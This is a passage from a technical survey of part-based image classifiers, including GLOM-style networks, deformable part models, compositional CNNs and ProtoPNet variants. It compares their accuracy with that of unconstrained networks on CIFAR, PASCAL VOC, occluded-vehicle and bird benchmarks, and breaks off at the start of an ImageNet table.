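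These results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for its use on photographs. The network received the parts as input, so it did not have to find them. Training also used the correct class and pose of the whole object as labels at every ellipse, which directly pushed the object-level vectors of one object's ellipses to match. It remained unclear whether islands would form over real parts without such labels.

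### Agglomerator

*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) presents Agglomerator, a GLOM-style network that classifies images. A few convolutional layers turn a 32-by-32-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid, with one column per grid cell. The version used for the accuracy tests has three levels and updates its vectors six times. Each update combines Hinton's four contributions using learned weights.

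Training has two stages. The first pulls together the top-level vectors of two altered copies of the same image and pushes them away from those of images in other classes. The second freezes the network and trains a classifier on its output. Neither stage uses information about which patches belong to the same part. Hinton had warned that contrasting whole images makes sense for scenes but not for the objects within them, since two crops of one photograph can show different objects.

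Garau and colleagues tested Agglomerator on smallNORB, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Its error on smallNORB was 0.01%, lower than that of any capsule network in their comparison, and its 0.30% error on MNIST was close to CapsNet's. Its error was higher on the colour photographs.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
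|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 6.8 million | 10.6% | 82.0% |
| Agglomerator | 72 million | 11.15% | 40.97% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 6.41% | 27.76% |
| ConvMLP-L | 43 million | 1.40% | 11.40% |
| ViT-L/16 | 632 million | 0.85% | 6.75% |

Agglomerator halved CapsNet's error on CIFAR-100. But it was 4.7 points less accurate than ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 13.2 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, even though it had 42 times as many weights. Garau and colleagues mark the last three networks as pretrained on ImageNet, which would explain some of the difference. They did not pretrain Agglomerator on ImageNet because they lacked the computing power, and they trained it on a single consumer graphics card.

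The attention that is supposed to form the islands did not make Agglomerator more accurate. After 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the error was 12.8% with attention and 12.7% without it. Garau and colleagues argue that attention is still essential for interpretability because it lets the islands emerge.

The evidence for the islands consists of pictures that reduce each vector to an arrow drawn over the image. For an aeroplane, neighbouring arrows differ at the lowest level, form several groups at the middle levels, and form two groups at the top, one for the plane and one for the background. Even these two groups are similar, because training for classification pushes every location towards the label of the whole image. The pictures don't show how often the middle groups match a wing or a tail, and none of the five datasets has the part labels needed to measure this.

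### Fewer weights and more uniform islands

*Agreement aware and dissimilarity oriented GLOM* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of weights in the original Agglomerator from 72 million to 2 million. Its network combines neighbouring top-level vectors before passing them to the classifier, and emphasises vectors that differ from their neighbours. Most of the original weights were therefore in the layers that process the columns' output.

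The smaller network's error was 10.90% on CIFAR-10 and 41.31% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the published figures for Agglomerator. However, Zeng and colleagues' own 72-million-weight baseline had an error of 9.1% on CIFAR-10, so by that comparison the reduction lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to strengthen the islands. At each update, their network draws together vectors that are already similar and pushes dissimilar ones apart. This reduced the CIFAR-10 error by 0.7 points in the small network and 0.1 points in the large one.

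To measure the islands, they calculated how much the vectors at each level vary across an image. Islands should be larger at higher levels, so the variation should fall from bottom to top. It fell in the new network, as Hinton's theory requires, but rose in Agglomerator. This is better evidence than a few pictures, but it measures only uniformity, and a collapsed network with the same vector everywhere would show no variation even though it had found no parts.

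Sambugaro, Garau and colleagues, in *Agglomerator++*, a follow-up from the group behind the original network, also used the same five datasets.

### Part knowledge from a segmentation model

Training on part outlines is a more direct way to obtain part-like islands. *Distilling Part-whole Hierarchical Knowledge from a Huge Pretrained Class Agnostic Segmentation Framework* (Radwan and Shehata, 2023) takes such outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines whatever lies at a chosen point. SAM gives three outlines for each point, because the point could belong to a whole, a part or a smaller part. For a point on a boy's hat, the outlines might enclose the boy, his head with the hat, and the hat alone.

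Radwan and Shehata divided each photograph into a 14-by-14 grid and obtained three outlines for the centre of every cell. They blacked out everything outside each outline and used a pretrained image encoder to turn the result into a vector. They then trained Agglomerator so that a small network could predict these vectors from the model's three levels, giving the whole-object level 70% of the training weight.

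Radwan and Shehata tested the new pretraining method on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. It reached 91.2% accuracy with 3.2 million weights, compared with 58.6% for Agglomerator's original pretraining. They conclude that the original method does not work well on natural images.

The improvement may not be due to part structure alone. The encoder that produced the target vectors had been trained on ImageNet-1k, which includes all ten Imagenette classes, so its vectors could have given Agglomerator information about the classes as well as the parts. Radwan and Shehata display the islands as coloured maps, in which the top level separates the foreground from the background.

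No one appears to have measured how well the islands in any of these networks match human-labelled parts. A test could use the part outlines in PartImageNet and measure, for example, how closely the best-matching island overlaps each labelled wing or leg.

### Untested at full scale

Capsule networks did badly on ImageNet, but the accuracy of the GLOM networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is unknown. The largest natural-image tests of Agglomerator and its variants used either CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images, or larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

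GLOM could scale better than capsules. Hinton shows that it is equivalent to a transformer with simplified attention and the same weights in every layer. Existing hardware and software run most of its operations efficiently, so the hardware argument made in defense of capsules applies less well to GLOM.

The small-scale results are discouraging. Agglomerator trailed ResNet-110 in accuracy by nearly three times as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and its original training method did poorly on ordinary photographs even with only ten classes. A larger training run might fix these problems or make them worse.

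Collapse also remains a problem. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, write that an implementation of GLOM has remained "elusive". When they trained their own earlier GLOM-style network to classify images, its internal vectors collapsed, and their attempts to use it for segmentation failed. They now propose to encode the relation between a part and its whole in the angle between their vectors, so that the two levels can't become identical. In a toy test with three part vectors and one whole vector, the parts settled at right angles to the whole after about 30 updates. Modi and Rawat acknowledge that a sceptic could call this a coincidence, since random high-dimensional vectors are usually nearly at right angles to each other anyway. They also show a face divided into five levels of parts, but leave quantitative results to a later paper.

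## Deformable part models and compositional networks

A deformable part model (DPM) detects an object by looking for its parts near the places where they usually occur. DPMs were among the best object detectors of their time, whereas capsule and GLOM-style networks performed worse than ordinary networks on photographs.

The main test for deformable part models was PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition to draw boxes around objects from 20 categories in everyday photographs. In *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model* (2008), Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan beat the best 2007 results in ten categories. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues present a fuller version in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (2010) and report the best score in nine categories of the 2008 competition and the second best in eight.

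### How a deformable part model scores an object

A DPM compares templates called filters with the image's histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each 8-by-8-pixel cell. Researchers designed HOG by hand, so a DPM learns its filters but not the features it compares them with.

A coarse root filter covers the whole object, and smaller part filters cover details at twice the resolution. In a face model, the root filter could capture the outline of the head, and the part filters could capture the eyes, nose and mouth. Each part has an anchor, its ideal position relative to the root. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) compares the link between part and root to a spring. Stretching the spring lowers the score, and training sets its stiffness and rest position.

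For a root at position *p*₀ and *n* parts at positions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

score = Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ **F**ᵢ·**φ**(*p*ᵢ) − Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ **d**ᵢ·(*dx*ᵢ, *dy*ᵢ, *dx*ᵢ², *dy*ᵢ²) + *b*

The first sum measures how well each filter **F**ᵢ matches the HOG features **φ**(*p*ᵢ) at its position. The second is the deformation penalty, in which *dx*ᵢ and *dy*ᵢ are the part's horizontal and vertical distances from its anchor and **d**ᵢ contains four learned coefficients. The constant *b* makes the scores of different models comparable.

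For every possible root position, the DPM puts each part where its match minus its penalty is highest. Suppose a wheel's coefficients are (0, 0, 1, 1), which makes the penalty the squared distance from the anchor. The wheel filter's match is 5 at the anchor, 9 at a position one cell right and one up, and 12 at a position three cells right and one down. Subtracting the penalties of 0, 2 and 10 leaves 5, 7 and 2, so the DPM puts the wheel at the second position, where it adds 7 to the object's score.

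A single arrangement of parts can't represent every view of an object, so the DPM learns several models for each category. For example, one bicycle model represents side views and another represents front views. The detector uses whichever model scores highest.

The training images have boxes around whole objects but no part labels, and nobody chooses or names the parts. Training alternates between placing the parts where the current filters score highest and adjusting the filters and penalties to separate objects from background.

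Still, people can inspect the parts, and the parts' positions accurately reflect the computation because they are terms in the score. For example, the cat detector's 20 highest-scoring false detections were all boxes around a cat's face, too small to count as correct. Felzenszwalb and colleagues could explain the error by looking at the learned filters. Many training photographs showed only the face, and one of the two cat models had become a face model.

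The parts also improved detection. PASCAL VOC measures average precision, which is high if a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than 50%. On the 2006 images, adding parts to a single root filter raised average precision from 24% to 38% for people and from 48% to 55% for cars.

### Overtaken by learned features

R-CNN, a detector based on a convolutional network, ended the DPM's lead. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. Ross Girshick, the paper's first author, was also one of the DPM's developers. R-CNN has no explicit model of parts. It proposes about 2,000 regions per image, stretches or shrinks each to a fixed size, and passes each through the network. A linear classifier for each category then scores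 the resulting features.

The table gives mean average precision (mAP) over the 20 categories. SegDPM, which combines a DPM with a segmentation system, led the PASCAL VOC leaderboard when R-CNN appeared.

| Detector | VOC 2007 test | VOC 2010 test |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| SegDPM | – | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with box correction | 58.5% | 53.7% |

R-CNN beat the standard DPM by 20.5 points of mean average precision on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set without bounding-box regression. With a deeper network and bounding-box regression, it reached 66.0%.

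These results don't show how much of the 20-point gap, if any, is due to using parts, because R-CNN also had better features and more training data. Its network was trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC, while the DPM used hand-designed features. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) came closer to isolating the effect of parts by building a DPM on features from an ImageNet-trained network and comparing versions with and without part filters on the VOC 2007 test set.

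| Features | Root filters only | With eight parts | Gain from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | 25.2% | 33.7% | 8.5 points |
| Learned | 43.3% | 44.4% | 1.1 points |

Parts helped much less once the features were learned. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues suggest that the filters in the network's last convolutional layer already acted as parts. Some responded to cat heads, human faces or the upper-left quarter of a circle. When the researchers removed the explicit parts and let these responses shift by one cell, mAP rose to 45.2%. R-CNN scored 44.2% with nearly the same features and no fine-tuning. The remaining gap to the fine-tuned R-CNN is weak evidence about the value of parts, because the DPM's network was not fine-tuned.

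The same paper proves that a DPM can be rewritten exactly as a convolutional network. Finding the best position for a part is a general form of max pooling, a standard operation that keeps the largest value in a small window. Part structure was therefore compatible with deep learning, and some later detectors used both. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017), for example, describes a network that learns to align movable parts without part labels and with only a little extra computation.

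### Compositional networks

Compositional networks instead use parts to recognise partly hidden objects. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) replaced the classification head of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with a model of where parts should occur.

The head starts with a dictionary of feature clusters. At each position *p*, the backbone produces a feature vector **f**ₚ, scaled to length 1. Clustering the vectors from all the training images gives a set of typical vectors **μ**ₖ, also of length 1. Image patches close to the same cluster centre tend to look alike and often show the same part, such as a wheel. The likelihood of a feature vector under cluster *k* is

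*p*(**f**ₚ | *k*) = exp(*σ* **μ**ₖ·**f**ₚ) / *Z*(*σ*)

where *Z*(*σ*) is a normalising constant and *σ*, which Kortylewski and colleagues set to 30, controls how quickly the likelihood falls with distance from the centre. A vector whose dot product with the centre is 0.9 is about 20 times as likely as one whose dot product is 0.8.

Next, the head learns where each cluster tends to occur in each class. The likelihood of **f**ₚ for class *y* is Σₖ *α*ₚ,ₖ,ᵧ *p*(**f**ₚ | *k*), where the weight *α*ₚ,ₖ,ᵧ is large if cluster *k* is common at position *p* in objects of that class. For example, a car model gives high weights to tyre clusters where tyres usually appear. Each class has four models, intended to cover different viewpoints. The head is generative because it models the features an object should produce, as well as the boundary between classes.

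The last component is an outlier model for whatever is blocking the view. It consists of five sets of cluster weights learned from photographs without any of the target objects. These weights don't depend on position or class. At each position, the class score uses either the object model or the outlier model, whichever fits the features better.

Suppose a tree hides the back half of a car, and the network evaluates four positions. The table shows hypothetical log-likelihoods, which are closer to zero when a model fits better. The outlier model scores −3 at every position.

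| Position | Car model | Bus model | Car, with outlier model | Bus, with outlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | −1 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Front door | −1 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Tree | −9 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
| Tree | −9 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | −20 | −18 | −8 | −12 |

Without the outlier model, the tree lowers the car's score so much that the network outputs "bus". The outlier model makes the two hidden positions add the same amount to both classes, so the result depends on the visible parts.

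Comparing the models also gives a map of the hidden regions. The map is faithful to the head's computation because the same comparison determines the class score. Kortylewski and colleagues checked such maps against the true outlines of the obstacles and found them more accurate than an earlier compositional model's, but they tested only images that each model had classified correctly.

### Accuracy on clean and occluded images

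Kortylewski and colleagues first tested the network on vehicles from PASCAL3D+, pasting white boxes, noise, textures or other objects over them. All the networks had trained only on unobstructed images. On clean images, the compositional network scored 99.3% and a fine-tuned VGG-16 scored 99.2%. With other objects covering 60–80% of the vehicle, the compositional network scored 88.4% and VGG-16 scored 62.2%.

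An earlier compositional model, separate from the backbone, scored only 92.1% on clean images. The new head avoids that loss by training together with the backbone and combining features from two layers. Both layers matter, since a version with only the earlier layer scored 97.4% on clean images and one with only the later layer scored 72.8% under the heaviest occlusion by objects.

The more realistic test used photographs from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, in which real objects blocked the view. Kortylewski and colleagues trained the networks on images of unobstructed vehicles, then repeated the training with artificial obstacles pasted over the images.

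| Share of vehicle hidden | Test images | VGG-16 | Compositional | VGG-16, pasted obstacles | Compositional, pasted obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,036 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 20–40% | 768 | 88.7% | 95.3% | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| 40–60% | 306 | 78.8% | 90.9% | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| 60–80% | 73 | 63.0% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 90.4% |

On clean images, the networks differ by only 0.3 points. Under the heaviest occlusion, the compositional network leads by 23.3 points after ordinary training and by 9.6 points after training with pasted obstacles. That level has only 73 images, so 9.6 points is a difference of seven images. At 40–60% occlusion, training with pasted obstacles reduces the lead from 12.1 points to 1.9.

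The number of classes is also small. All the objects are vehicles, and PASCAL3D+ takes its categories from PASCAL VOC, which has only seven kinds of vehicle. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to artificially occluded objects from ImageNet, including some that were not vehicles, in a longer paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. They also added two stronger backbones, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, and report that the compositional head improved all three backbones by a large margin on occluded objects.

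### Whether robustness to occlusion comes from parts

The compositional network's main benefit is its accuracy on partly hidden objects, which a comparison on clean images alone would not have shown. Its lead there is large enough to matter for a system such as a self-driving car, which has to recognise a pedestrian behind a parked van.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from the parts. The comparisons on vehicles do not include a network with the part model but without the outlier model, which prevents a hidden region from counting against the correct class. Kortylewski and colleagues point out that some other networks combine parts into wholes but have no mechanism for handling occlusion. However, the two components depend on each other, because the network needs an estimate of where a wheel should be to decide that something is blocking it.

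Another specialised design, TDAPNet, uses attention to suppress features from hidden regions. It averaged 92.8% on the artificial tests, compared with 95.4% for the compositional network and 83.6% for VGG-16. On the MS-COCO photographs, after training on unobstructed images, it averaged 86.5%, compared with 93.0% for the compositional network and 82.4% for VGG-16. TDAPNet was thus nearly as accurate as the compositional network when obstacles were pasted in, but 6.5 percentage points less accurate when they were real.

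It is unclear whether large unconstrained models have closed the gap. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt are all older convolutional networks, and none of these tests includes a vision transformer or a self-supervised backbone. The gap may be smaller today, because pasting obstacles over the training images removed more than half of VGG-16's deficit under the heaviest occlusion, and some vision transformers learn to fill in hidden squares during pretraining.

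But better features may raise accuracy without making a network less sensitive to occlusion. When Girshick and colleagues fine-tuned R-CNN, its precision improved both for the objects it handled best and for those it handled worst, but the gap did not shrink. A fair test would attach an ordinary head and a compositional head to the same recent backbone, train both on images with pasted obstacles, and compare them on many classes of naturally occluded objects.

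### Discovering parts from class labels

More recent part models are designed to find parts that people would recognise, while still training only on class labels. *PDiscoNet* (2023) describes a classifier for closely related categories, such as bird species. The network learns a fixed number of part maps, each of which should highlight the same part in every image. It combines the features under each map into a part vector and predicts the class from these vectors. In one experiment on PartImageNet, the network learned eight parts.

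Class labels alone do not ensure that a map covers a sensible part, so training also needs assumptions about what parts look like. PDiscoNet's training favours small, compact parts, which suits a beak but not a snake's body or a pair of wings.

*PDiscoNet* reports more consistent and better-located parts than earlier methods, with no loss of classification accuracy. However, its part maps follow object outlines less closely than those of a method based on large-scale self-supervised training, and the paper warns that background can then affect the part vectors. For example, if a "tail" map includes some of the water behind a duck, the network could use the water to identify the species while the map suggests that it used the tail.

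*PDiscoFormer* (2024) relaxes the assumption that parts are small and compact. It instead uses a total variation penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring positions in each map. The penalty discourages ragged, scattered maps but allows a part to be large or in several pieces, so one map can cover both wings.

PDiscoFormer also uses a DINOv2 vision transformer as its backbone, so comparing it with the original PDiscoNet measures the combined effect of the new backbone and the looser penalty. The paper also compares it with a version of PDiscoNet that has a transformer backbone, and still reports better parts and better classification. The backbone therefore does not explain the whole improvement, but the two effects are hard to separate completely because the looser penalty relies on features that already group related regions together.

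Pardyl and colleagues later adapted PDiscoFormer's training penalties for DisParQ, which needs no class labels. In both PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer, the maps show which image regions the network used, but the details that distinguish one species' wing from another's are in the part vectors, which people cannot read directly.

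## ProtoPNet: recognising birds by comparing parts

ProtoPNet is an image classifier that compares regions of a photograph with examples of parts from its training images. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to identify bird species and car models using class labels but no part labels. Each example, called a prototype, belongs to one class and usually shows one part, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. People can look at the photograph a prototype comes from, whereas PDiscoNet's part vectors are not linked to specific photographs.

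Cynthia Rudin is a co-author of ProtoPNet, so the model and its descendants are a good test of her claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Some descendants match the accuracy of unconstrained networks at recognising birds. But in a 2024 test on ImageNet, ProtoPNet and one descendant fell 10 to 12 points short, and two other descendants ran out of memory.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

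ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, such as VGG-19, ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121, followed by two small layers. Together, these layers turn a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors. Each vector describes one region of the image and contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

A prototype is a vector of the same length. The bird classifier has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, or 2,000 in total. Its prototype layer computes the squared distance *d*² between every prototype and every vector in the grid, then converts each distance into a similarity score:

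similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*))

The logarithm is natural, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. If *ε* is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. The score approaches zero as the distance grows.

Each prototype now has 49 similarities, which map where the photograph resembles it. Max pooling keeps only the highest, which measures how strongly the part appears at its best-matching location. ProtoPNet represents parts explicitly, but not the relations between them. It has no equivalent of the springs in a deformable part model, and its head doesn't use information about whether the beak is near the eye.

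The final linear layer scores each species as a weighted sum of all the similarities, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow on a branch, and a simplified ProtoPNet has only three prototypes. The table gives hypothetical squared distances between each prototype and three regions of the image. The last column gives the similarity for the closest region, with *ε* set to 0.0001.

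| Prototype | Bird's head | Bird's wing | Branch | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.02 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.93 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 1.20 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 3.04 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.30 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 1.47 |

The first prototype matches the bird's head best, with a similarity of log(1.02 / 0.0201) = 3.93. The Brewer's sparrow prototype also matches the head best, but less closely. If each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1, the clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.93 + 3.04 = 6.97 and Brewer's sparrow scores 1.47. Between these two species, the probability of a clay-coloured sparrow is 99.6%. The extra wing prototype gives the clay-coloured sparrow an advantage it would not have in the full network, but it would still win if only the head prototypes counted.

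Because the class score is a sum, people can see how much each prototype contributed to it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a stored head with a similarity of 6.50, and its wing matches a stored wing with a similarity of 4.39.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. A prototype's weight is 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, so resembling a wren prototype counts against being a sparrow. The loss in this stage has three terms:

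loss = classification loss + 0.8 × *D*ₒwn − 0.08 × *D*ₒther

For each training image, ProtoPNet finds the smallest squared distance between any region and any prototype of the correct class. *D*ₒwn is the average of these distances over all images, and *D*ₒther is the same average for prototypes of the wrong classes. For the sparrow photograph above, the smallest distance is 0.02 to a prototype of the correct class and 0.30 to one of a wrong class. Reducing *D*ₒwn brings at least one region of each image close to a prototype of the correct class, which produces clusters. Increasing *D*ₒther separates the clusters of different species. The coefficients 0.8 and 0.08 come from *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), which follows Chen and colleagues' setup.

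After this stage, a prototype is a vector that may not correspond exactly to any image. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same species. To display the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its similarity map to the size of that image and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. Later work has questioned whether such rectangles show what the prototype responds to.

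Projection moves the prototypes, which could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged under certain conditions, mainly that the prototypes move only a little and the correct class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, that lead must be at least about 14 points in the class score, so the theorem doesn't cover close calls between similar species.

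The third stage retrains only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero so that the network relies less on reasoning by elimination. Training can repeat all three stages several times.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, but researchers have to check the third. Nothing in the loss refers to beaks or wings, and Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes represented background. They could remove many of these automatically, because the training patches closest to a background prototype tend to come from several species.

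### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with unconstrained networks with the same backbones, using photographs cropped to the bird. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) later compared the published ProtoPNet results with those of newly trained unconstrained networks. The table gives accuracy on CUB-200-2011 for the five backbones that appear in both papers.

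| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Unconstrained (Chen and colleagues) | Unconstrained (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | 85.9% |

In the original comparison, ProtoPNet ranged from 2.9 points more accurate than the baseline for VGG-19 to 3.5 points less accurate for ResNet-152. Against the newer baselines, it is 3.1 to 8.2 points less accurate. The ProtoPNet figures are the same in both comparisons, so the change is due to the baselines.

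Tan and colleagues used a simple training recipe. They trained every layer for 100 rounds with an ordinary classification loss and varied the images only by random horizontal flipping. Their account of the training doesn't mention cropping, which makes the task easier. Three ProtoPNets scored 78.0%, 80.2% and 80.1% on cropped images, but the same three scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% on full ones. If Tan and colleagues used full images, a fair comparison would show a gap about five points larger.

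Chen and colleagues raised accuracy by adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones. The combination reached 84.8% on cropped birds, close to some of the best networks of the time. On cars, a similar combination reached 91.4%, and single ProtoPNets were within three points of their baselines. However, combining unconstrained networks usually improves their accuracy too, so the combined ProtoPNets are not directly comparable with a single network. Combining three ProtoPNets also means that a person has 30 prototypes per species to inspect.

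### Descendants of ProtoPNet

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, divide prototype models into a backbone, a prototype layer and a prediction head. Most of ProtoPNet's descendants modify the last two or the training loss:

- TesNet trains the prototypes of each class to point in perpendicular directions, so that they don't all represent the same feature. It compares vectors by the angle between them.
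- ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype, and learns which classes use which prototypes.
- ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, a prediction goes right if the image contains a close match for the prototype there and left if it doesn't, until it reaches a leaf that holds the class scores. A tree nine levels deep needs only nine comparisons per image.
- *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2022) divides each prototype into pieces that can move relative to one another to fit the bird's pose. This resembles a deformable part model, but a convolutional layer predicts how far each piece moves.

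Another model derived from ProtoPNet, *PIP-Net* (2023), keeps a linear scoring layer but adds a self-supervised loss. Its scores can also show when an image belongs to none of the known classes.

The next table shows how the first four performed on CUB-200-2011, according to Tan and colleagues.

| Model | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 68.7% | 70.1% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 72.4% |
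| ProtoPool | 78.4% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 77.9% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| TesNet | 81.4% | 82.8% | 82.7% | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| Unconstrained | 81.2% | 82.3% | 86.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

TesNet is 0.2 to 0.7 points more accurate than the unconstrained network on three of the five backbones. It is 1.3 points less accurate on DenseNet-161 and 3.5 points less accurate on ResNet-152, the two backbones on which the unconstrained networks are most accurate. ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet are less accurate than the unconstrained network on all five.

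ProtoTree has the shortest explanations and by far the largest accuracy gap, at 11 to 15 points. The gap may be so large because a wrong turn near the top of the tree sends an image to the wrong leaf, while in ProtoPNet other prototypes can outweigh one bad match. ProtoTree's accuracy also depends on its backbone, and it reaches 82.2% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs.

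### How far tuning closes the gap

The accuracy of a prototype model depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, the weights of the loss terms and the number of prototypes. Willard and colleagues suspected that some of the published improvements were due to better settings, so they built a common framework called ProtoPNeXt and searched for good settings automatically. Each combination of backbone and design had the same budget of four graphics cards for three days. They used full photographs of birds and set aside a tenth of the training images to choose between settings.

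The biggest improvement came from having ProtoPNet compare vectors by cosine similarity instead of distance. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so a faint and a strong version of the same feature count as a match. On all six backbones, the first settings the search tried with cosine similarity beat the best it found with distance. Willard and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity explains much of the advantage of TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, which both use it. Allowing the prototypes to deform made little difference in their tests.

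*Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, a 2026 paper by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, largely the same group, reports that five designs, including ProtoTree, are more accurate with cosine similarity than with distance. Its appendix gives results for the original ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 after tuning. Accuracy rose from 69.2% with distance to 78.6% with cosine similarity on DenseNet-161, from 84.5% to 86.5% on ResNet-50, and from 69.2% to 73.4% on VGG-19. On DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50, rescaling all the vectors to the same length before computing distances produced nearly the same accuracy as cosine similarity, so ignoring length accounts for most of the benefit there.

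Whether this closes the accuracy gap again depends on the baseline. *This Looks Better than That* lists an unconstrained network for each of its six backbones, and the tuned prototype models beat four of them. The differences range from 7.7 points ahead on ResNet-50 to 2.7 points behind. But the paper describes a search for good settings only for the prototype models. On the four backbones the two papers share, Tan and colleagues' unconstrained networks are 5.2 to 8.6 points more accurate than the tuned prototype models. If Tan and colleagues cropped their images, cropping could account for about five points of that difference. Tuning has clearly improved ProtoPNet, but it may not have made it as accurate as a well-trained unconstrained network.

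The best tuned model scores 86.4%. Its ResNet-50 backbone is the only one of the six pretrained on iNaturalist, a dataset of wildlife photographs. An unconstrained ResNet-50 should also benefit from this pretraining, so the listed baseline of 78.7% looks low.

Performance on cars is another reason for caution. A tuned ProtoPNet with cosine similarity scored 84.5% on DenseNet-161, compared with TesNet's published 92.6%, and 82.3% on VGG-19, compared with 90.6%. The original dataset is no longer available, so Moffett and colleagues used an unofficial copy with known labelling errors, which may explain some of the difference.

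Tuning can make a prototype model simpler with little loss of accuracy. When Willard and colleagues tuned for both accuracy and a measure of prototype quality, accuracy with ResNet-50 fell by only 0.2 points. One of their models reaches 86.2% accuracy with 253 prototypes, barely more than one per species and about an eighth as many as the original ProtoPNet uses.

### A gap that changes sign

In *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 516 insect species and found that it could be either more or less accurate than an unconstrained network, depending on the backbone. Some species had far more photographs than others, so they reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each species and so gives rare ones equal weight.

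| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Unconstrained | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.4% | 70.1% | −2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 78.3% | −0.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.5% | 84.0% | +3.5 |

ProtoPNet probably had a capable team, since Chen and Rudin worked on it, but it still trailed on the backbone that gave the best results. The 0.7-point lead on ResNet-50 could be due to chance, especially since rare species have few test images but count as much as common ones.

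Chen and colleagues' original bird experiments showed a similar pattern, with ProtoPNet ahead on both VGG backbones and behind on the ResNets and DenseNets. ProtoPNet's extra layers and training stages may make up for some weaknesses of an older backbone. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate backbone for classifying insects with or without prototypes, but adding them lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points.

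### The ImageNet test

The birds in CUB-200-2011 all share the same body plan, while the classes in ImageNet range from dogs to vehicles. Tan and colleagues write that none of the earlier prototype methods had been evaluated on ImageNet. They took the released code for four of these methods, changed the number of classes and prototypes, and attached each model to a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet.

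| Model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
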